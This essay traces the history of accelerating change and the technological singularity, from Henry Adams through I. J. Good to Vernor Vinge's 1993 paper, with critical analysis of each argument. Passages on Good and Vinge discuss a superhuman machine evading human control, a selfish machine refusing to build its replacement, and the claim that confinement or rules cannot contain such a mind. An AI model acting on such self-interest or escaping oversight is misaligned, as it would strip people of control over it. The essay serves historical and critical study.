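# Accelerating technological change and the idea of a "singularity" in late-twentieth-century futurist writing

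## What did "accelerating change" and "singularity" mean, and who used the ideas before Vinge?

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress gets faster over time. The singularity, as the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word, is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and past experience stops being a guide. Between about 1980 and 2000, a loose group of computer scientists, novelists and magazine editors joined the two ideas. They argued that engineers were using computers to design better computers, and that this was shortening the time between advances. Some of them expected the process to end in a break with all earlier history. Both ideas were older than this group. An American historian had drawn a law of acceleration from coal statistics in 1904, and by 1959 a British statistician had described machines that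 design better machines.

The argument contains three separate claims, which its supporters and critics often treated as one. The first is that progress is accelerating. The second is that feedback causes this acceleration, because the products of progress (instruments, computers, trained people) help to make the next round of products. The third is that there will be a break, after which people can no longer use the past to predict the future. Each claim can be true without the others. Invention might speed up simply because a growing population contains more inventors. Feedback might be real but weak, so that growth stays steady or fades. A single discovery could transform human life after centuries of steady progress. A chart of rising output can therefore provide evidence about acceleration, but it cannot show what causes the rise or where it will lead.

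In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) sorted the later literature and concluded that careful accounts of the singularity share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the human range. Most of the writers before Vinge did not include superintelligence in their accounts.

### Shapes of growth

Writers used "accelerating change" in two senses. Some meant only that each decade brings bigger gains than the last, which is true of any exponential growth. A savings account that pays 7 per cent interest, for example, earns more money each year than the year before, even though its interest rate never changes and its balance doubles about every ten years. Others meant that the doubling time itself was shrinking, which is a much stronger claim.

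Growth with a shrinking doubling time can be hyperbolic. Suppose a quantity takes 30 years to double, then 15, then 7.5, and so on. The intervals add up to 60 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times in that span and the formula reaches infinity at the end of it. An S-curve begins like an exponential and then levels off below a ceiling, as the number of bacteria in a dish does when food runs short. In the table, all three quantities start at 1. The exponential doubles every ten years, the hyperbolic quantity doubles at the intervals above, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 20.

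| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 32 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 64 | infinite | 15.4 |

For fifty years the hyperbolic column shows the least growth of the three. It catches up with the exponential only around year 59, a year before the formula breaks down. The exponential and the S-curve are so close at year 10 that an observer whose measurements were off by a tenth could not tell them apart, so early data are of very little use in determining whether a ceiling exists.

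On ordinary graph paper, an exponential curve looks nearly flat at first and then seems to turn sharply upward. The position of this bend depends on where the chart ends. Drawing the same curve to year 100 instead of year 60 moves the apparent turning point forty years to the right. Technologists therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. On this scale, an exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, hyperbolic growth still curves upward, and an S-curve visibly flattens. One chart can also show values that differ by a factor of a million. The drawback is that a straight line is easy to extend, and nothing on the chart shows how far it is safe to do so.

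The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components manufacturers could most economically fit on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to about two years. At that pace the count rises 32-fold in one decade and about a thousandfold in two. The "law" describes a pattern in one industry's output, which the industry had to keep spending money to maintain. No principle of physics requires it. It also covers only the number of components, not the speed or price of computers or the quality of their software. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, observe that Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil nevertheless took it as a template for technology at large. The growth Moore described was exponential, with a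 fixed doubling time, so it does not become infinite at any date.

### What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function stops being well behaved, often because its value grows without limit. The function 1/x equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and has no value when x is zero. The hyperbolic column above has a singularity at year 60. When a physical theory produces a singularity, physicists usually conclude that the theory no longer applies there.

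The most famous singularity is at the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives an infinite density and an infinite curvature of space-time. Around it is the event horizon, the boundary from behind which no light or other signal can reach an outside observer. Nothing need become infinite at the horizon itself. Futurists drew on both pictures, but Eden thinks the horizon explains their meaning best, because people living before superintelligence cannot foresee what follows it, just as an astronomer cannot see inside a black hole. This version of the idea doesn't require an infinite growth rate, so refuting infinite growth does not refute it.

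### Coal, comets and Henry Adams

The historian Henry Adams wanted to find laws of history like those physicists had for moving bodies. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he measured progress by coal output, as he thought the nineteenth century had agreed to do. The useful power from the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

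That reckoning includes a correction for better engines, since engineers in 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton of fuel as in 1840. Six doublings make a factor of 64. Without the improvement in engines, the tonnage rose perhaps 16- to 21-fold, doubling every fourteen or fifteen years. Adams's ten-year figure thus combines the growth in fuel burned with the gains in engine efficiency. For his second example, the ocean steamer, he took the 30,000 horsepower that a passenger could hire in 1905, halved it for every ten years back to 1835, and arrived at 234 horsepower. Writing about himself in the third person, he called this "accuracy enough for his purposes." He quoted no measured figure for 1835, so the calculation illustrates his law but doesn't test it.

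Adams acknowledged that he had no statistics for the years before 1820. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of fifty or twenty-five years, and he carried the same rate back to 1400. Growth whose doubling time falls from twenty-five years to ten is already faster than exponential. He then proposed a still faster formula of squares for what he called a law of mind, in which the force of one century is multiplied by itself to give the force of the next. A series starting at 2 would continue 4, 16, 256, 65,536. He added that any other formula would do as well, and he left the corrections to the statisticians. The chapter opens with the warning that "images are not arguments", and its mathematics is best read in that light, since Adams was sure of the acceleration but not committed to a particular formula for it.

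He said little about feedback. His main image was a comet falling toward the sun, which speeds up because something outside pulls it. Two of his remarks hint at another mechanism, though he did not build them into his law. Before he was six he had seen the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the daguerreotype arrive, and he could never work out which had most hurried the others along. He also noticed that the number of people pursuing new forces had grown from some scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, with instruments that amounted to new senses.

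Adams predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in complexities that earlier minds could not imagine. Another generation of the same movement would require a new kind of social mind. The human mind had always managed to respond so far, he wrote, "but it would need to jump." He also listed quieter endings: a comet swings round the sun into a new equilibrium, an explosive spends itself, and a plant reaches its limits of growth. The last is an S-curve, though he did not call it that. *Is energy the god of progress?*, an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, describes his worry that Atlantic civilisation might fall, as Rome had, by using too much energy too quickly.

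Fisher and Severini, who count Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity, report that by 1909 he had gone further, extending the law to thought and expecting progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The coal figures don't imply infinite growth, since doubling every ten years from 1900 to 2000 gives a large but finite factor of 1,024.

Buckminster Fuller, the American designer best known for the geodesic dome, looked at materials instead of fuel. In *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938) he coined the word "ephemeralization" for engineers' tendency to do more and more with less and less. A favourite later example was a quarter-ton communications satellite that outperformed 175,000 tons of transatlantic cable. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969) he attributed the trend to know-how, which he argued can only increase because people learn something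 more every time they use it. This is a claim about feedback in human learning generally, not in any particular machine. He expected it to produce enough for everybody, provided that people chose to design for that, and he described no point past which experience would be useless.

### A conversation with John von Neumann

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through a sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and the design of electronic computers. Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of twenty-five years, wrote the memoir for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In it he recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed, he wrote, to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race",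 after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on.

Later writers have relied heavily on this remark. Ulam did not present it as a quotation, although in the previous sentence he had quoted von Neumann directly on the possibility that humanity's curiosity about science might one day cease. He gave no date for the conversation and did not say which speaker chose the phrase. In a letter accompanying the first draft, Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The remark became more definite in retelling. Eden says von Neumann forecast the arrival of the singularity, whereas Ulam wrote only that events gave the appearance of approaching one.

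The phrase "essential singularity" probably came from complex analysis, the branch of calculus that deals with complex numbers, where it was already a standard term. Eden derives the futurist term from black holes, but that origin is unlikely here because the name "black hole" came into use only in the 1960s. Near a pole, a simpler kind of singularity, a function heads for infinity. Near an essential singularity, it comes as close as one likes to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood. Taken literally, the metaphor therefore suggests wild unpredictability more than infinite speed. One page later, Ulam used another term from the same field when he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, but it cannot pass through a singularity. Ulam may,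 however, have meant "essential" only as emphasis.

The sentence describes acceleration and at least the appearance of a break, but gives no mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge judged that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Ulam credited von Neumann with amazingly correct guesses about the course of the Second World War, but added that his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards had proved wrong.

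### I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, stated the feedback claim most sharply. Good (1959) set out the main idea in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which was based on a lecture at IBM. He argues that once engineers have a good enough machine, at a cost of say $100 million, they can use it to design a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expected machines to take over the problems of science and technology, so that people would no longer need to work. The outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

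Six years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) presented the argument in the five-step form that became famous.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
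4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Gizmodo, a technology site, has called this argument "a simple and elegant proof". It is elegant, but it has gaps. The definition implies that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself. That step assumes that since people managed to design this machine, a superior designer should be able to design a superior one. This is reasonable unless the first machine is already close to the limit of what anyone can build. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly. If each generation improved on its parent by only half as much as the parent had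 improved on its own, the total improvement would never exceed a fixed ceiling. The argument also treats design as the bottleneck, but a new machine needs parts, factories and experiments too, and even a brilliant designer may have to wait for them.

Some of these doubts appear in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where Good gave an earlier version of the argument. He defined "explosive" development as far faster than any science had ever seen, a more modest standard than infinity. He conceded that machines might have a ceiling and merely be useful for translation, information retrieval and uninspired music, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. A note to the paper suggests that a brain, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation above a certain number of neurons. An editor added in brackets that some scientific problems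 might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

The definition leaves open whether anyone could build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good's case that someone could rested on costs. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because the usual method of producing human brains was easier. Good answered that if such a machine was possible at all, one of twice the price could probably be ultraintelligent. He explained his reasoning more clearly in the 1962 paper, where he argued that the hard part was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times more money, but getting from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage extra. People would then educate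 the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good was assuming that differences in intelligence which look enormous to people are small differences in hardware, a guess about brains that he had no machine to test.

He also addressed the worry that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He replied that it could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

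I. J. Good gave a date with each version of his prediction, and the last one allowed the most time. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole transformation. By 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century, but none existed by then.

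Good was more anxious than his phrase "last invention" suggests. He began his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that such a machine would be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". In the 1959 report, he feared that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size, and that people would then go almost at once from having no very good machines to having a great many superb ones. He therefore urged work on simulated intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

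Unlike Adams's argument, Good's does not require technology to have accelerated in the past. Even if technology had advanced at a steady pace since the Stone Age, a machine that designs better machines could still set off runaway progress. A chart of coal output or chip density would be evidence only about when somebody might build such a machine. Good also expected a break with the past, in which the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he did not call it a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that the intelligence explosion is now often called by that name, and he treats Good's paper as the source of the basic argument.

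### Acceleration as an illness, and the end of progress

By the mid-1960s, talk of accelerating change was common well outside computing. Platt (1965) wrote that changes had come faster in the previous two decades than ever before, but he complained that people judged them on too short a time scale and missed that they were living through a transformation to a new kind of life.

The journalist Alvin Toffler brought the theme to a mass readership in 1970 with *Future Shock*. He based the title on "culture shock", the disorientation of a traveller in a strange society. Future shock was the same distress in people who had stayed at home while their society changed around them. Toffler was concerned more with the speed of change than with its direction, because he believed that people can adapt only at a limited pace.

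To show how unusual the present was, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of sixty-two years each. People spent 650 of them in caves. Only in the last seventy could people use writing to communicate from one lifetime to the next, only in the last six did masses of people see print, and only in the last two did anyone use an electric motor. Most of the goods in daily use dated from the 800th lifetime, which he therefore saw as marking "a sharp break with all past human experience". As further evidence, he noted that agriculture employed fewer than 15 per cent of the working population in a dozen major countries and under 6 per cent in the United States, and that in about 1956 white-collar workers had become the majority of the American labour force outside farming.

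The employment figures are solid evidence of a large change. The lifetimes are weaker evidence, since the result depends on which inventions are listed. Toffler also relied on the economist Kenneth Boulding, who had remarked that for many statistical series the date that divides human history into two equal halves lay within living memory. This is a property of all exponential growth, so it does not show that a generation is unique. When output doubles every fifty years, half of everything ever produced dates from the last fifty years, whatever the year. Boulding's observation therefore fits a constant growth rate as well as a rising one. Commentary's *Apocalyptic Thinking* found some of Toffler's material striking but his handling of it often very naive. Its example was a linguistic argument that rested on an unwarranted assumption about the size of the English vocabulary in the sixteenth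 century.

Toffler also made the feedback claim. In a passage quoted in Erasmatazz's *Future Shock* (2025), he wrote that "technology feeds on itself" and so makes further technology possible. All three claims therefore appear in Toffler's *Future Shock*, but Adams and Good placed the break in the future, while Toffler thought his readers were already living through it and worried about whether they could bear it.

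Gunther Stent, a molecular geneticist, accepted that progress had been speeding up but concluded that it would slow down. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary of *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that belief in progress was recent and Western, and depended on restless people who were raised on the work ethic and found satisfaction in conquering a hostile nature. He thought their accelerating success was about to destroy the idea of progress itself. He was describing negative feedback, in which the products of progress slow further progress and growth follows an S-curve.

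Stent modelled his forecast on his own science. Dickerson, in a review of *The Coming of the Golden Age*, described the book as two independent works in one volume, the first a personal history called "The Rise and Fall of Molecular Genetics". Stent had watched one field pass through classic, romantic and dogmatic periods within a working life. Extending that pattern to all of civilisation is a large step, and a science can run out of great questions while its results open up others. His forecast still improved on the extrapolators' by naming something that might bring the curve down. The journal *Zygon*, in its *Reviews* section, grouped the book with two others as "three American apocalypses".

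Vinge later adopted Stent's golden age as his picture of the alternative future, in which machines never become self-aware and people have more technical riches than they can absorb. He also noted that Stent had written, on page 137, that the appearance of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn the forecast.

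## How did Vernor Vinge frame the singularity?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, began publishing science fiction in 1965. He came to the idea of the singularity through a difficulty in writing stories, and his early remarks on it focus on how it affected novelists. In 1993 he presented a full argument that the singularity was coming and gave dates for it.

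*Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) traces the difficulty of portraying superhuman intelligence to his first story idea, about a man with computer-enhanced intelligence. Vinge's younger sister persuaded him to write about a chimpanzee instead, and "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine Analog in 1966. When he later tried to sell the story about the man, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge could write the chimpanzee because the experiment in the story raised it only to human intelligence, which an author knows from experience. An author portraying a mind better than his own would have to invent thoughts he is unable to have.

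In notes to his 1987 collection *True Names...And Other Dangers*, excerpted in Leggiere (1998), Vinge recalled that a straightforward extrapolation of technology had left him "precipitated over an abyss". The best a writer could do was creep up to the edge. His novella "True Names" (1981) does this with a hacker called Mr. Slippery, whose old human self becomes "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

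Campbell's objection is narrower than the idea Vinge drew from it. An author who cannot reproduce a chess master's reasoning can still report that the master won. Vinge needed a further premise to get from a mind that nobody can write to a future that nobody can foresee. He had to assume that such minds would be the ones making history.

### The 1982 panel and the Omni column

Vinge linked the two in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference with Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. The accounts of what he said are his own, given about twenty and thirty years later. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled saying that things would be very different soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence. The "creative impetus would not be from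 us", he said, so the result would be in some sense unknowable.

Vinge illustrated the point in Wired's *Vernor Vinge Is Optimistic About the Collapse of Civilization* (2012). If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People failed to predict the consequences of earlier inventions but could understand them once they arrived. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to produce a world that unaided people could not understand even while living in it. He thought his only special contribution to the panel was the word "singularity", since the idea of superhuman machines went back at least to the 1950s.

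Vinge wrote about the singularity in January 1983 in "First Word", an opinion column in the popular science magazine Omni. In about 900 words, he argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that nobody would be able to see past that point in history, any more than into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". It is the earliest use of the word in this sense recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction.

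This comparison places the singularity at the centre of the black hole. When Vinge recalled the panel, he used a different property of black holes, that an outside observer can learn only a few kinds of facts about them. Both images describe a limit on knowledge, but neither gives a reason to expect such a limit. Much later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he explained that he had also been thinking of the mathematical sense, but that nothing need become infinite.

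Vinge also complained in the column that the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He argued that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. His next novel, *The Peace War* (1984), is a post-holocaust adventure that fits this pattern. Ten years after the column, he described the same problem as "an opaque wall across the future". Writers had once placed godlike technology millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now reached it soon. This is evidence of what technically minded novelists expected, but they would have had the same problem even if their expectations had been wrong.

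### Marooned in Realtime

Vinge wrote about the singularity in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) without describing it. His characters own devices that create a "bobble", a sphere inside which time stops, so a person can skip centuries in an instant. Those who come out after about 2250 find the cities in ruins and no people. SF Encyclopedia observes that bobbles let the story jump over the period in which, by implication, the singularity took place.

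The travellers entered their bobbles at different dates, and each brought the technology of the time. Those who left even a few years later are therefore more powerful, and the differences widen towards the end. One slightly superhuman group in the early twenty-third century learns to distil antimatter directly from the sun and to build a time machine. A somewhat more intelligent group, only two years later, finds such projects boring. The detective hero, who left around the end of the twenty-first century, can talk to the most advanced survivors, but they also left before the disappearance and can only guess at its cause. Two of them suggest that humanity grew into something more intelligent and moved on. Vinge leaves the question open, and an alien attack remains possible. According to *Rainbows End* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the survivors must work out how to reach a singularity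 of their own.

Vinge invented the dates in *Marooned in Realtime*, so the novel is not evidence about real technology, but it shows that he did not always picture a separate machine overtaking humanity. In 3:AM's *time will tell*, he said that both the novel and "Bookworm, Run!" were about intelligence amplification, his term for raising human ability through computers, networks and interfaces. In this view, the people who disappeared had taken part in every stage of the change, and it was a mystery only to those who skipped the last stage.

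### Four routes and a date

Vinge turned the idea into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented on 30–31 March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract states that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge listed four ways in which this might happen:

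1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. Links between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence. This reasoning is sound if the routes can fail independently. If each of the four had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 76 per cent. But Vinge added that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so one stall in the chip industry could block all three. Vinge (2013) conceded in a note to a reprint, *Technological Singularity*, that the biological route also depends on hardware indirectly. Because the routes share this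 requirement, having four of them gives much less assurance than it would if they were independent.

The word "awake" suggests consciousness, but I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion required only that a machine be better than people at designing machines, which it might be without having any experiences. Vinge did not separate consciousness from this kind of ability, which affects how strong some of his critics' objections are.

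Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades, a trend for which he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years. To avoid a forecast that could be postponed indefinitely, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

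The paper also reports disagreement about how far computers were from matching the brain. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity, the date at which computers match the estimated raw processing power of the brain, was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware would close the smaller gap in about twenty years, around 2012, and the larger one in about sixty-six, around 2058.

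The majority's estimate for hardware parity with the brain was 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window. But Vinge also thought that the software would be tricky and involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If so, parity late in that range would put self-aware machines outside his window. He could answer that networks and interfaces might produce superhuman intelligence before parity, but he gave no trend line for those. The steady hardware trend is evidence about when powerful enough hardware would be available, but using it to predict superhuman intelligence by 2030 requires judgement.

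### From faster minds to a runaway

Vinge next claimed that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection can work. The world serves as its own simulator, since a species in effect tests a new design by living or dying with it. People can simulate the results of different actions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argued that by building machines to run such simulations at much higher speeds, people were entering a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

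In Vinge's comparison, progress speeds up because simulation replaces physical trials. A person who imagines a bridge collapsing saves the cost of building it, and a computer that tests a million imaginary bridges saves more. But a simulation helps only as far as its model of the world is accurate, and improving the model often requires experiments that faster thinking can't shorten, such as growing a crop. The shift from natural selection to human thought also changed the method, from physical trial to mental rehearsal, whereas Vinge mentions only a change of speed between human thought and his machines in this passage. Later in the same paper, he denied that speed alone produces the most important kind of superhuman mind.

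Vinge wrote that, from the human point of view, the change would throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century. He said he could offer only analogies for what would follow in the first days or months, chiefly the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview, he called his claim "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it takes only a small leap to imagine that people would soon make, or cause to be made, smarter ones. This claim doesn't depend on the evolutionary analogy, but it has the same gaps as Good's argument and leaves open how fast the later steps would be.

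Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann's idea concerned technological progress in general. Good had hoped that a superhuman machine would be docile, but Vinge replied that people could no more use one as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people. He said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. This is a little hard on Good, who in 1959 had named extermination as one possible outcome. Vinge's comparison also leaves out a difference that might matter, since rabbits did not design people or choose people's aims. Vinge did argue, though, that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules would reliably keep a superhuman mind safe.

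### Why competition would make it unavoidable

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He mentioned the novel *Dune*, in which the law forbids making a machine in the likeness of the human mind. In reality, he argued, every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

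Here Vinge argued from incentives rather than from comparisons with animals. He assumed that each step benefits whoever takes it, and that no authority can make all the competitors stop together. He cited no historical cases for either assumption and did not discuss technologies that states had restricted by treaty. The argument is strongest for the early steps, where a company that automates its accounts gains an advantage over one that doesn't. At the last step, it conflicts with his reply to Good that the machine would not be anybody's tool. If so, whoever builds it first may gain nothing, and a competitor who understood this would have a reason to hold back. The race would then continue to the end only if someone misjudged the danger, hoped to stop just short of it, or feared a rival's machine more than their own.

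Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable, but that people could partly shape the form it took. He observed that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that people were free to set the initial conditions, although they might not know which nudge was right. He looked to intelligence amplification for a better form of singularity.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, the figure he used as an illustration, it would live through a year in about 32 seconds. "Strong superhumanity" is more than greater speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be. To illustrate the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought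 the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

The dog example is an intuition pump, a simple case meant to prompt a judgement that most readers will share. It is less clear how far that judgement applies to people. Humans write down what they learn, build instruments and correct one another, so a thousand years of human thought has produced insights that nobody had at the start. A very fast human mind might go much further than a very fast dog. Vinge acknowledged that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, but he believed that thinking about the strong kind would give the best guesses about the world after the singularity.

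Vinge's most definite proposal about strongly superhuman entities was that they would probably communicate at variable rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could also copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought this would upset deeply held ideas about the self.

In the kindest outcome Vinge could imagine, humans became their own successors and could live as long as the universe. Even then, a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. To go on living it would have to grow, and it might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. The worst outcomes included the physical extinction of humanity, and a world in which human-equivalent minds served as components of larger ones. Vinge concluded that the new era was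 too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only thin connections between them.

### The case for intelligence amplification

Vinge suggested that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building an artificial mind, which was what most people discussing the subject imagined. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on people should be simpler than first working out what people are and then constructing machines that fully match them. He also thought this amplification had already begun, since every improvement in people's access to information in some sense raised their intelligence above its natural level. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written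 intelligence test.

That example supports a weaker claim than the one Vinge needed. A team's perfect score on a test written for people does not show that it can think in ways beyond any human being. If the slower human partner still has to read, judge and decide, that may also limit the team's speed in a way that would not affect a machine working alone.

Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, hoping this would encourage research on such partnerships as earlier tournaments had encouraged chess programs. He also proposed computer access that did not tie the user to a desk, decision-support systems that took guidance from users as well as giving it, and software that would make a group more effective than its individual members. Of all the projects on his list, he thought the worldwide Internet was moving fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before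 anything else". He credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, with helping administrators keep computer systems from breaking down under their own complexity.

Vinge also considered direct connections to the nervous system. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick their words from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might provide about a million bits per second, but would require a huge number of precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. Adding such a channel to an adult brain looked harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

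Vinge had hoped that discussing the amplification of human intelligence would yield clearly safer approaches, but he admitted that it had not. One reader of a draft told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge suggested that because humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, a mind built from nothing might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". By 2005 he thought that governments could not ban secret military work on amplification, but could partly remedy the problem by encouraging public research and spreading its benefits as widely as possible.

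In the 2012 Wired interview, Vinge limited his claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable to people who, like himself and his interviewer, had not amplified their intelligence. He recalled a friend in robotics who accepted all his other claims but argued that the future would be intelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as the friend intended to do. Vinge agreed that the world after the singularity would make sense to people who had amplified themselves.

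### Symptoms, and the future without a singularity

The 1993 paper includes a list of changes that people should notice as the singularity approached:

- Other creative workers would run into the science-fiction writers' dilemma. Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce everything visible.
- Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs. Programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already removed most low-level drudgery, and truly productive work was becoming the domain of a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Predictions of true technological unemployment would at last come true.
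- Ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace.
- The singularity itself would loom larger over human affairs until the notion was a commonplace.

Vinge cited his own experience as evidence that ideas were spreading faster. When he started writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead seemed more like eighteen months. He acknowledged that his imagination might be fading with age, though he saw the same effect in others. He repeated the point to Salon (1999), recalling that in the early 1960s it had been easy to come up with ideas that would not become real for twenty or thirty years.

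The symptoms are weak tests because each has other possible causes. Cheaper communication spreads ideas faster whether or not anyone is close to building a superhuman mind, and software can put skilled people out of work without being able to improve itself. Vinge also expected critics of machine intelligence to have "good press" until hardware matched the brain, so a lack of impressive machines before then would not count against his prediction. He thought the event that set off the runaway would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

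Vinge took a greater risk of being proved wrong when he tried to describe what people would see if the singularity was not going to happen. It might never come, he wrote, if neurons were as powerful as the workshop's more cautious minority supposed, or if Roger Penrose or John Searle was right. Penrose, a physicist, held that human thought includes something no computation can reproduce. Searle, a philosopher, held that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle's argument challenges the claim that computers will be "awake", but it does not rule out runaway improvement, because a machine that understood nothing in his sense might still design better machines.

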